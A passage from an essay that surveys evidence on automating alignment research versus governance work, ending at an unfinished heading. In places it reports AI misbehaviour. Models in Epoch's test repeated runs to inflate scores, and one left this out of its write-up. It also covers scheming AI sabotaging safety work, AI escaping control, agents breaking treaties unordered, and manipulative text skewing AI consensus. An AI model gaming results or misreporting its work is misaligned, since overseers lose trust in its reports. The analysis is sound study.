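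AI does much worse when it has to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to raise their scores by luck. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

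The training data for two newer models probably included the human method, and the models still didn't fully match it. So having the idea isn't the only difficulty. But Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of a different unpublished conference paper, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU time for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But when the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, they clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

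Most of the failures came from poor judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now out of date, but newer ones have limits too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of those models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee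 on the organisation's own tasks. (Epoch's work is at least as close to a think tank's as to a laboratory's, so this is no evidence that technical research is the harder of the two to automate.)

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because Claude can lead a quarter of the tasks in a research programme while people choose the projects, divide them up and decide which results to believe. None of the measurements covers alignment research separately, though one of the two questions Kirgis and colleagues used, about how to control the personas that language models adopt, is close to it.

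### Four categories of alignment research

David Africa, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and graded the personas paper, had proposed an explanation for this pattern in March 2026 that divides alignment research into four categories.

- Specified technical execution means carrying out a task with clear instructions, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work means finding a way forward within a known field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy (an AI's habit of telling users what they want to hear).
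- Formalization means turning a fuzzy concern into a precise question. A researcher might try to define "deceptive alignment" well enough to be confident that a test for it really tests for it.
- Strategic judgement means deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, and how far to trust a model given conflicting evidence.

Africa expected AI to take over nearly all specified execution within six to twelve months, and the engineering that agents did a few months later fits that forecast. He thinks formalization is the main bottleneck. In three of the five research agendas he considered, the researchers explicitly say they haven't found the right precise questions. AI can suggest twenty possible definitions, but a person has to recognise the one that captures the concern. He guessed that this sort of help might roughly double the pace, and that no larger jump would come before about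 September 2027.

That guess rests mostly on insiders' opinions, and Africa himself calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also fits his account imperfectly. The human authors had already written the research questions, so the agents didn't have to do the formalization, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. The agents failed later, at open-ended technical work, which Africa expected to be less of an obstacle.

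Judgement may also be improving faster than he expected. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Africa also allows for a sudden change. Better ways to check claims about alignment could turn formalization into ordinary open-ended work, and a machine might be able to reach research taste by searching.

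Even if Africa is right, his argument applies only to some researchers. He wants the field to fund researchers with good taste instead of funding people mainly to implement others' ideas. A junior engineer on an alignment team is therefore about as exposed to automation as a junior analyst who tracks state bills.

### Writing two definitions

Africa's five properties let us compare a technical task directly with a policy task. Suppose a researcher has to define deception so that a test can detect it in a model, and a legislative lawyer has to define "large developer" for a bill like SB 53. Both are writing a definition, so the comparison doesn't set difficult work in one field against routine work in the other. The ratings below are rough judgements.

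| Property that speeds automation | Defining deception for a test | Defining "large developer" for a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Poor: a model could pass the test and still deceive | Fair: an analyst can list the companies covered |
| Clear specification | Poor: finding the specification is the task | Fair: sponsors can say whom they want to cover |
| Fast feedback | Fair: experiments take days, but may measure the wrong thing | Poor: companies may take years to react |
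| Plentiful training data | Poor: the field is young | Good: many laws define firms by size |
| Few fields involved | Poor: machine learning, psychology and philosophy | Poor: law, economics and machine learning |

On these ratings, AI would take over the lawyer's definition before the researcher's, which is the reverse of what the case for moving to governance assumes. The result depends on the choice of tasks. Running a standard benchmark would rate as easier to automate than the lawyer's task on every row, while the bargaining over SB 53's revenue threshold, which the lawyer's task excludes, would rate as hard to automate on most of the five. Still, anyone who expects people to keep doing policy work because nobody can check it easily should expect people to keep writing the researcher's definition for the same reason.

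### Errors that reviewers don't see

Poor checking also means that AI may get the work wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that this could lead a company to release a dangerous system by accident, even if the AI isn't scheming. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard for a good answer and which people misjudge in systematic ways. The paper gives four reasons why undetected errors are likely to be a bigger problem when AI does these tasks than when people do.

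1. Training rewards work that reviewers accept. It removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain are concentrated among the ones they miss.
2. AI's mistakes may not look like human mistakes, and a reviewer's experience is of human ones.
3. AI may offer solutions that rest on arguments people can't evaluate.
4. AI systems often share training data, methods and even the same internal parameters, so they may all make the same mistake.

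Extra reviewers help less when they share the same mistakes. If three reviewers each have a one in five chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in 125. If they are copies of one model and always miss the same flaws, all three will miss it one time in five, so the extra reviews add nothing. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that combining even correct findings can produce an overconfident verdict that a system is safe.

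The existing experiments give this argument mixed support. The models in Epoch's experiment inflated their results, but the researchers noticed because they read the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of dull negative results. Neither experiment provides much evidence about errors that the human experts also missed.

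If the remaining errors are the ones people can't see, hiring another person to read the output won't catch many of them, so the paper isn't simply a case for more human review. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have to train agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably. The leading candidates for doing this are scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI's work, and training on checkable tasks in the hope that good behaviour carries over to fuzzy ones. Both need technical research first. A company could skip that research and automate anyway, as a think tank can skip checking its memos, but the consequences would be far worse.

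### Alignment research as normal science

Carlsmith's essay gives a more hopeful answer. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that hold up. He includes mathematics in this group because its methods of checking are strong. In conceptual research, people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

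Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to judge it about as well as they judge other experiments. He adds that some of it aims to improve a measurable score. Kirgis and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), whose AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A program could score the results, and the agents reportedly beat a human baseline.

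He then proposes using research that people can check to help with research they can't. Large numbers of automated researchers could run experiments on scalable oversight, on tools for seeing inside models, on detecting schemers, and on whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Better checking methods would make it safer to automate conceptual work. This answers Bowkis and colleagues only if the experiments are reliable, because an undetected error in a test of an oversight method could make people trust the method too much.

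The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rated their confidence in their verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5, which supports Carlsmith's claim that experts can judge empirical work. But they had spent months on the same questions as the papers they graded, and grading took them days. A laboratory whose agents write a hundred papers a week would not have a hundred such experts to grade them. Both papers were also plainly bad. Spotting a subtle flaw in an impressive paper is harder, and the safety of a powerful model may depend on catching it.

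Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that every field has evaluation problems. If these problems also slow commercially valuable research, companies will spend heavily to solve them. He admits that the solutions could arrive late, after AI has sped up the development of more capable AI.

### If capabilities research speeds up more

That admission turns the objection into an argument for governance. Much of capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, consists of improving numbers that a computer can calculate without an expert's judgment. Pretraining loss, for instance, measures how well a newly trained model compresses text. No comparable number shows whether a model is aligned, so the same agents could speed up capabilities more than alignment.

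Suppose that, at a human pace, a dangerous system and the research needed to make it safe are both six years away. AI then makes capabilities research three times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. The dangerous system arrives after two years, and the safety research arrives a year later, even though AI has sped it up.

One remedy is to slow capabilities down. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Companies would not cross a limit until they reached a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes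 the idea but warns that loss does not capture what a model learns in the later, reinforcement-learning stage of training.

Someone has to negotiate such limits and get rivals to keep to them. That need would be just as great if AI could write every memo and make every phone call, so this case for governance doesn't depend on governance resisting automation. (It does leave open how much an extra person would add, which matters for dividing human effort.)

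It is uncertain whether a gap between capabilities and alignment is opening. METR measured how fast capabilities are improving, but nobody has an equivalent figure for alignment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for better metrics, warns that existing data may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. I think a gap is likely because capabilities work is easier to check than alignment work, but its size is unknown.

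Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long pause. He thinks that with a shorter one, a lot depends on whether people can safely automate alignment research. A six-month delay is much more useful if someone has good questions for the automated researchers and can tell which of their answers to believe.

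## The view that governance should be sped up with AI

If AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, governments and companies have less time to agree on limits. Some people therefore want to speed up agreement too, by having AI do more governance work and do it sooner than it otherwise would.

Carlsmith's account of the alignment problem leaves room for speeding up governance with AI. In his account, the danger comes when a developer's most powerful system is more capable than the developer knows how to make safe. AI that helps build better AI raises capabilities in a feedback loop. But AI can also drive a safety feedback loop by helping with whatever protects people, which for Carlsmith includes coordination and governance as well as alignment research. This loop can raise the level of capability that people can handle, or hold capabilities back until people can handle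 them. Holding capabilities back is mostly a job for governance, though Carlsmith spends far more time on alignment research.

In the earlier example, the dangerous system arrives after two years and the safety research after three. An agreement to wait one year would close the gap if the parties reached it within two years. If negotiations would normally take 30 months, the agreement would come too late, but tools that shortened them by a quarter would allow the parties to finish just before the deadline.

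### Tools for judgement and agreement

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the same point about timing in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They argue that some uses of AI reduce risk, that people can make those uses available sooner, and that even a small speed-up matters if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

Some of the tools they want would improve judgement. Governments could use a forecasting system to anticipate the likely effects of a new capability, and a system with a good enough record might lead two governments that distrust each other to expect the same things. Other systems would check facts or help people think through moral questions.

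Another group would help people reach agreements and keep them. Negotiators often miss deals that everyone would prefer, because time is short, there are many parties, or nobody wants to reveal what they would accept. An AI system could search a large number of possible agreements for ones that different coalitions might support, and could process each side's private information in confidence. AI could also help to verify treaties, for instance as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees. (The remaining tools deal with specific dangers, and include automated alignment research, information security and monitoring for new pandemics.)

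Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build the most profitable tools anyway, so advocates might bring those forward by only weeks or months. They see more room with tools that have few paying customers, and suggest four ways to speed them up:

- collect training data and write tests for the task, such as a benchmark for negotiation;
- improve what existing models can do, through further training and the software around them;
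- persuade companies and governments to give the task more computing power;
- deal with obstacles outside the AI itself, such as a poor interface or an agency that isn't ready to adopt the tool.

Creating benchmarks would only partly address the weak feedback that Todd expects to slow AI down in politics. A benchmark can score whether simulated parties reach a deal, but not whether a governor would have signed it.

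They also advise people to start by automating frequent tasks with clear inputs and outputs. Tracking state bills fits that description but the bargaining over SB 53 doesn't, so advocates who follow this advice may speed up analysis first and leave negotiations as slow as before.

In 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps 30% of people working to reduce existential risk should focus on such tools, and that more than half might do so eventually. These figures are rough judgements, but one of their reasons is relevant to the advice to move into politics. They argue that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for a few important opportunities to have influence. Building tools is also closer to a technical researcher's existing work than lobbying is.

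One objection is that rivals will get the same tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt partly accept this, warning that small cliques could use coordination tools to take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could also make threats more credible. The objection is stronger for some tools than for others. Software that plans a lobbying campaign loses much of its value once the other side has it too, but a system for verifying a treaty is useful only if both sides accept it. This difference is a good reason to work on verification tools before persuasion tools.

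### Cotra's plan for a short window

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, described a more urgent version to 80,000 Hours. She thinks that once AI has automated AI research, there might by default be about 12 months before AI becomes powerful enough to escape human control. As soon as society learns that this period has begun, she argues, it should redirect as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it.

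Cotra wants AI to work on aligning the next generation of systems, find and patch flaws in critical software before attackers can use them, and help detect new pathogens and produce countermeasures. She also wants it to help people reason together and find compromises, including policies that many people like and agreements on how to divide resources in space.

The plan is compatible with a pause. Cotra points out that by default almost all AI labour would go into making more and better AI, that under a full stop none of it would, and that there are many options in between. She would rather the transition took ten or twenty years than one. Much of the extra time would then be for protective work.

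Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies didn't redirect enough labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put only 100 of them on safety, for fear of falling behind its competitors. A law could require a larger share, but regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research, and Cotra doubts that they have the technical expertise to do so.

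The plan could also fail if the AI is scheming, or if the window lasts only days or weeks, which is too short to redirect anything. Cotra sees scheming as a risk for more than alignment research, since an AI that wanted power would also have reason to sabotage biodefence or tools that help people think clearly.

The last possibility Cotra raises, that AI might become excellent at AI research while remaining mediocre at negotiation and policy design, matters most for governance. She expects AI to do worse the further a task is from machine learning and software engineering, and says it already helps her friends in machine learning far more than it helps her with grant decisions. If that pattern holds, AI will speed up governance least when faster governance is most needed. Cotra would try to fix this during the 12-month window by having AI that is good at AI research fill the gaps in its own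 skills. That would use up some of the window, but writing tests in advance, as Forethought recommends, would save time.

Governments and nonprofits might not get the best models. Cotra thinks companies will probably still be selling access when the window opens, but a company that pulled far ahead could keep its strongest system to itself, or computing power could become too expensive for governments and nonprofits to afford. Regulators would then be trying to restrain a company with better tools than they had.

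### What has to start early

Some protective work takes a long time however much AI is available. Cotra's main example is building stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. AI may be able to help someone design a pathogen before it is much help with manufacturing. She also expects AI to be better at proposing a plan than at running one for a year with thousands of people, because a reader can rate a proposal straight away. She advises people to consider specialising now in whatever AI is likely to be worst at when the window opens.

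The same reasoning applies to some laws. Her plan depends on people outside the companies knowing that the window has opened, so she wants companies to report regularly on how well their best internal systems perform and how much authority they give those systems. For example, she would like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews. She mentions SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws of this kind. Counting from the failed bill before it, SB 53 took longer to pass than the whole window would last. A legislature that starts work on a reporting law only when the window opens will finish too late, and without the law, people outside the companies may not know that it has opened.

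Organisations also need to prepare their own procedures. At Open Philanthropy, Cotra says, a junior employee's proposal passed through two to four layers of people before approval, and nobody would want to spend a billion dollars on AI labour that way. A funder or ministry that hasn't decided in advance who can approve such spending could spend much of the window arguing about it. So even someone who expects AI to do most governance work within a few years has reason to want people making these preparations now.

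### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 5,734 participants in the UK that tested an AI tool for reaching agreement. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and several universities, called the tool the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It used Chinchilla, a language model that is very old by current standards.

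The procedure began with a group of about five people and a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements.
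4. The group members ranked these, and then each wrote a private critique of the winner.
5. The system used the critiques to write revised statements. The members ranked those too, and finally chose between the original winner and the revised one.

A round took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six, in which one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced negotiator. The system took seconds, while people took minutes.

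The process also increased agreement within groups. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

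However, views converged to a similar extent in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence may come from mediation in general rather than from AI. This hardly weakens the case for using AI to speed up governance, since a machine that mediates only as well as an amateur could still do it for thousands of groups at once.

The statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

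In April and May 2023 the researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, over three weekly sessions. They found some evidence of a shared shift in opinion on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

The Brexit result suggests that the main weakness of negotiating aids is that they don't create the will to agree. Participants in the experiment gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, because the statements weren't binding. A company facing SB 53's audit requirement would have had to pay for audits however well the requirement was worded. A human or AI mediator can help parties find a deal they would all accept, but sometimes no such deal exists.

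### From five people to a thousand

A government would want to consult far more than five people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI system would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and then among the clusters. The idea still needs testing in practice.

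The extra layers are needed because people can't easily check a single summary of 1,000 opinions, which might be bland or even include opinions that nobody expressed. An official who receives such a summary can either trust it or reread the opinions, and rereading them uses up the time that AI saved. With layers, the official could check a few tables in full. That would catch invented opinions, but a minority view might still drop out when the system merges the tables.

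Cotra describes the same dilemma in AI safety work. If people check everything, they slow the work down, and if they check nothing, they hand AI the power to take over. Officials with a deadline will be tempted to check too little. (This could eventually weaken human control over institutions, which is a separate argument for keeping people in charge of political decisions.)

Faster mediation also doesn't reduce the time participants need. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives to deliberate for them. A study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI, although the study didn't test real AI output.

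*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas never thought deliberation should be steered towards consensus. The objection is less of a problem for a treaty negotiation, where the parties want an agreed text, than for a citizens' assembly, where a clear account of the disagreement may be more useful.

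AI representatives would need to know what people want. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested whether models could predict this, using data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main programmes in the 2022 presidential election. After training on half of the participants, the best model predicted about 77% of the other half's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people who had been to college than for those who had not. These models are old, and newer ones may well be more accurate. But a representative that is wrong about a quarter of the time, and more often for some groups than others, is a poor basis for a decision.

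A second experiment used AI agents to stand in for Swiss members of parliament. Agents from the same party deliberated and produced a joint statement, and language models then rated how well it covered the range of views within the party. For the centrist party Die Mitte, the statements scored higher than the party's own press releases on 9 of 10 legislative projects. For the socially conservative EVP, they scored higher on only 3 of 7. Press releases are meant to show a united party, so they are easy to beat on diversity of views. Gudiño-Rosero also found that participants could skew AI-written consensus statements with manipulative text, though defences reduced the problem. The thesis warns against taking its results as proof that political decisions can be automated, and its agents never vote on their own.

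### Treaty-following AI

Besides reaching an agreement, each side has to believe that the other will keep it. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. For example, if two countries agreed to cap the speed of automated AI research, and an official in one of them ordered an agent to start a project above the cap, the agent would compare the plan with the treaty, conclude that it was a breach, and refuse.

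The proposal is partly a response to a problem that AI agents would create. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to law. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would benefit its government. The other country couldn't tell whether someone had ordered the breach, and would probably assume that someone had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. An AI agent has less reason to do any of this. In experiments cited in the paper, machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

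Treaty-following agents might also make inspections less intrusive. Governments have turned down arms control agreements because the monitoring would have exposed their secrets. If the agents refuse to break the treaty, inspectors have less need to watch everything a government does with them.

They would still have to confirm that the government is using those agents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements, and such a state could show inspectors a treaty-following agent while running a different one elsewhere. The proposal therefore changes what inspectors have to check, but it is unclear how much easier that makes their job. *Mind the Gap* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal issue and reliably decide to refuse. Lawyers disagree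 about what treaties mean, and a government is unlikely to deploy an agent that might refuse a lawful order in a crisis.

Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that changing states' willingness to make agreements and trust each other is difficult, and they aim instead to improve states' ability to commit. That would help two governments that both want to slow down but each fear the other will cheat. It would do little if one of them expects to win the race and so has no reason to sign.

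## What occupational data say about political jobs

The comparison between governance and technical research has so far relied on single tasks, such as tracking state bills or defining deception for a test. Labour economists have scored almost every occupation in the United States on how much of its work AI could speed up, and compared those scores with records of what people use AI for. Their studies cover jobs close to both politics and AI research, though none set out to compare the two.

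### How researchers score exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later studies build on. It started with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. GPT-4 and people familiar with language models then sorted the tasks into groups.

- A task is directly exposed if a chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time a person needs for it, at equal quality.
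- A task is exposed with software if the chatbot alone wouldn't save that much time, but a tool built on top of it could.
- All other tasks are unexposed.

"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped.

An occupation's score depends on how much weight it gives to tasks that are exposed only with software. Suppose a job has ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four are exposed only with software. The score is 0.3 if those four count for nothing, 0.5 if they count half, and 0.7 if they count fully. Eloundou and colleagues calculated all three versions but mostly used the middle one, because somebody has to pay to build the software and fit it into the work.

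### Scores for political and technical jobs

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) has the newest full list, which gives the middle score for 923 occupations. The paper is from October 2026, but it uses ratings from 2023.

The last column below shows the range each score could fall in if tasks exposed with software counted fully. These ranges follow from the score and the number of tasks, but Frank and colleagues don't give them.

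| Occupation | Tasks | Exposure score | If software counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 30 | 0.400 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Management analysts | 11 | 0.409 | 0.45 to 0.82 |
| Lawyers | 22 | 0.432 | 0.45 to 0.86 |
| Political scientists | 14 | 0.500 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Public relations specialists | 18 | 0.583 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Computer and information research scientists | 15 | 0.600 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
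| Data scientists | 16 | 0.750 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Computer programmers | 17 | 0.941 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Mathematicians | 11 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The first five occupations average 0.46, while data scientists, programmers and mathematicians average 0.90. At first sight, this is good evidence that humans will keep doing governance work for longer.

Much of the gap depends on which technical job we pick, though. O\*NET has no category for alignment researchers. The closest is probably computer and information research scientists, whose score of 0.600 is barely above that of public relations specialists. The closest match for someone who writes about AI policy may be climate change policy analysts, who score 0.536. Social science research assistants score 0.630, higher than the computer scientists. So the gap is large between political work and programming or mathematics, but small between political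 work and computing research. Alignment researchers do write a lot of code, but almost everyone in this debate already expects AI to take over that part of their work.

Giving half weight to tasks that need software may also exaggerate the gap. Mathematicians can score 1.000 only if all eleven of their tasks are directly exposed. Legislators could reach 0.400 with twelve directly exposed tasks, twenty-four that need software, or a mix of the two. Halving the weight of software tasks made sense in 2023, when few such tools existed, but it makes less sense now that Dean Ball can set up his own agents to track every state's AI bills. If those tasks counted fully, legislators could score as high as 0.80, and political scientists could match mathematicians.

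Small differences in the table probably mean nothing. Legislators get the same score as obstetricians and fashion designers, and lawyers get the same score as funeral home managers. Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same label for only about two-thirds of tasks, and that the human raters had little experience with most of the occupations.

### What people use AI for

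Ratings are opinions about what AI could do, so it helps to look at how people use it. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to the O\*NET work activities that the user was trying to do and those that Copilot did in response.

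The researchers score each work activity by multiplying how often Copilot completed the user's task by how often it could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work. If it completed the task 90% of the time and could handle that much of the work in half the conversations, the activity scores 0.45. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of Copilot use score zero. An occupation's score is the average of its activities' scores, weighted by their importance to the job.

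On this measure, most of the gap disappears. Political scientists score 0.391, mathematicians 0.386, public relations specialists 0.365, data scientists 0.357 and management analysts 0.353. Programmers and lawyers are not among the 40 highest-scoring occupations, the lowest of which scores 0.333. Their wider occupational groups still differ in the expected direction, with computer occupations averaging 0.29 and lawyers, judges and related workers averaging 0.17.

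Political scientists and mathematicians scored nearly the same partly because of Copilot's limits in 2024. People used Copilot for a larger share of mathematicians' activities (91% against 77%, weighted by importance), but it completed the task in 74% of the relevant conversations, compared with 87% for political scientists. If Copilot had completed mathematicians' tasks as often as political scientists' tasks, mathematicians would have scored roughly 0.45. Models have improved a great deal since then, so mathematicians would probably score higher than political scientists today.

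Data on the use of Anthropic's Claude show the gap again, at least for programmers. In a labour-market study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with what people use Claude for at work. Their measure gives more weight to tasks Claude does itself than to tasks it helps a person do. According to The Decoder, programmers and customer service workers were the most exposed. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic also took account of how often Claude succeeds, and found that it could do large parts of some jobs, including those of database architects.

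The two companies' results differ partly because their customers differ. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use Claude disproportionately for coding and mathematics, while their own data come from a free chatbot for the general public. Neither company sees who is doing the work, so a student who asks Copilot to explain proportional representation could raise the score for political scientists. Even data from offices are a poor guide to how people spend their working day. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each activity's share of use in the version of Copilot that Microsoft sells to businesses with that activity's share of work in the whole economy. The correlation for what users were trying to do was −0.01, which is effectively zero.

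Surveys avoid some of these problems. Anthropic began surveying Claude users in April and published the first results in its June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents said AI could do more of their work than the usage data for their occupation implied, and over 35% expected it to be able to do most of their work within a year. People in more and less exposed jobs expected about the same increase in how much of their work AI could do. If they are right, political jobs will become more exposed but remain less exposed than programming. However, the survey includes only people who already use Claude, so it leaves out legislators who don't.

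Together, the measures support the fairly narrow claim that AI can speed up more of a programmer's work than a lawyer's, and probably more than a legislator's. That difference is large in the 2023 ratings. The gap between technical research and policy analysis or public relations is small in the ratings and does not appear in the Copilot data.

### What the scores leave out

The 923 occupations do not include lobbyists, and the obvious substitute is public relations specialists. Their score may be about right for an advocacy group's communications adviser, but it is probably too high for a government-affairs lead.

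The task list for legislators may leave out much of their work. Eloundou and colleagues warn that dividing jobs into tasks could systematically omit tacit skills, and the bargaining over SB 53 would be hard to describe in such a list. The scores above also average over tasks without weighting them by time, so a task that takes a legislator all summer counts the same as one that takes ten minutes.

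The ratings are least reliable for the tasks this debate is about. Eloundou and colleagues found that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where AI might help in theory but several people would have to change their habits first. They also had trouble with tasks, including many decisions, where a rule or custom calls for human judgement. A rater who considered only the technology would call such a task exposed, but might not after considering the people involved.

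These omissions probably make political jobs look more exposed than they are. But they affect technical jobs too, since a list of tasks for computer scientists is unlikely to include judging whether a definition of deception captures the concern that prompted it. The data therefore don't show whether the true gap is wider or narrower than the measured one.

Combining several exposure measures doesn't remove the limitations they share. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts occupations into four levels of exposure, from low to very high, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last updated in August 2026. The categories combine three measures of what AI could do with two of what people use it for, including those by Eloundou and colleagues, Anthropic and Microsoft. BLS points out that all five treat a job as a set of independent parts and don't account for bottlenecks.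 The three measures of what AI could do also assume the technology of mid-2023 at the latest, so they are weak evidence of what agents that work alone for hours could do.

### Exposure and the demand for people

A high exposure score can mean that each person gets more done. Suppose that all tasks take equal time, the score is the share of tasks that AI speeds up, and AI halves the time those tasks take. A programmer with a score of 0.941 could then do about 1.9 times as much work, and a legislator with a score of 0.400 could do 1.25 times as much. Whether employers would then want more or fewer programmers depends on how much more programming they need.

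BLS expects demand to grow in some of the most exposed technical jobs. TechInformed reports that BLS projects 35% more data scientists and nearly 22% more computer and information research scientists over the decade to 2035, compared with about 4% growth across all occupations. Demand for AI systems is one reason. The projections show that a government forecaster can take AI into account and still expect a highly exposed occupation to grow. They cover paid employment in general, so they don't show that alignment research will need more people.

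Exposure has also predicted job losses poorly so far. Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment-insurance claims to estimate unemployment risk in each major occupational group. The risk began to rise in the exposed groups in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and levelled off afterwards. Rising interest rates seem to explain most of the change. Once the researchers accounted for them, exposure to AI explained almost nothing more about unemployment risk after ChatGPT's launch.

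Recent graduates had more trouble getting exposed jobs than earlier graduates did, but that gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. The claims data end in October 2025, and Frank and colleagues caution that their findings are not a forecast, since the length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling every few months.

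## How legislatures and governments use language models

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do. Congress and the British government have now used language models long enough that we can compare those estimates with practice. Much policy work falls into four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesizing it into advice, and drafting text. An aide working on a housing bill might collect existing laws and letters from constituents, interpret what each means for the proposal, synthesize them in a two-page summary for her boss, and draft the clauses.

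AI has automated some of these tasks. For others, it writes a first draft for a person to check, which shifts work to the reviewer and may not save much time.

### Congressional offices

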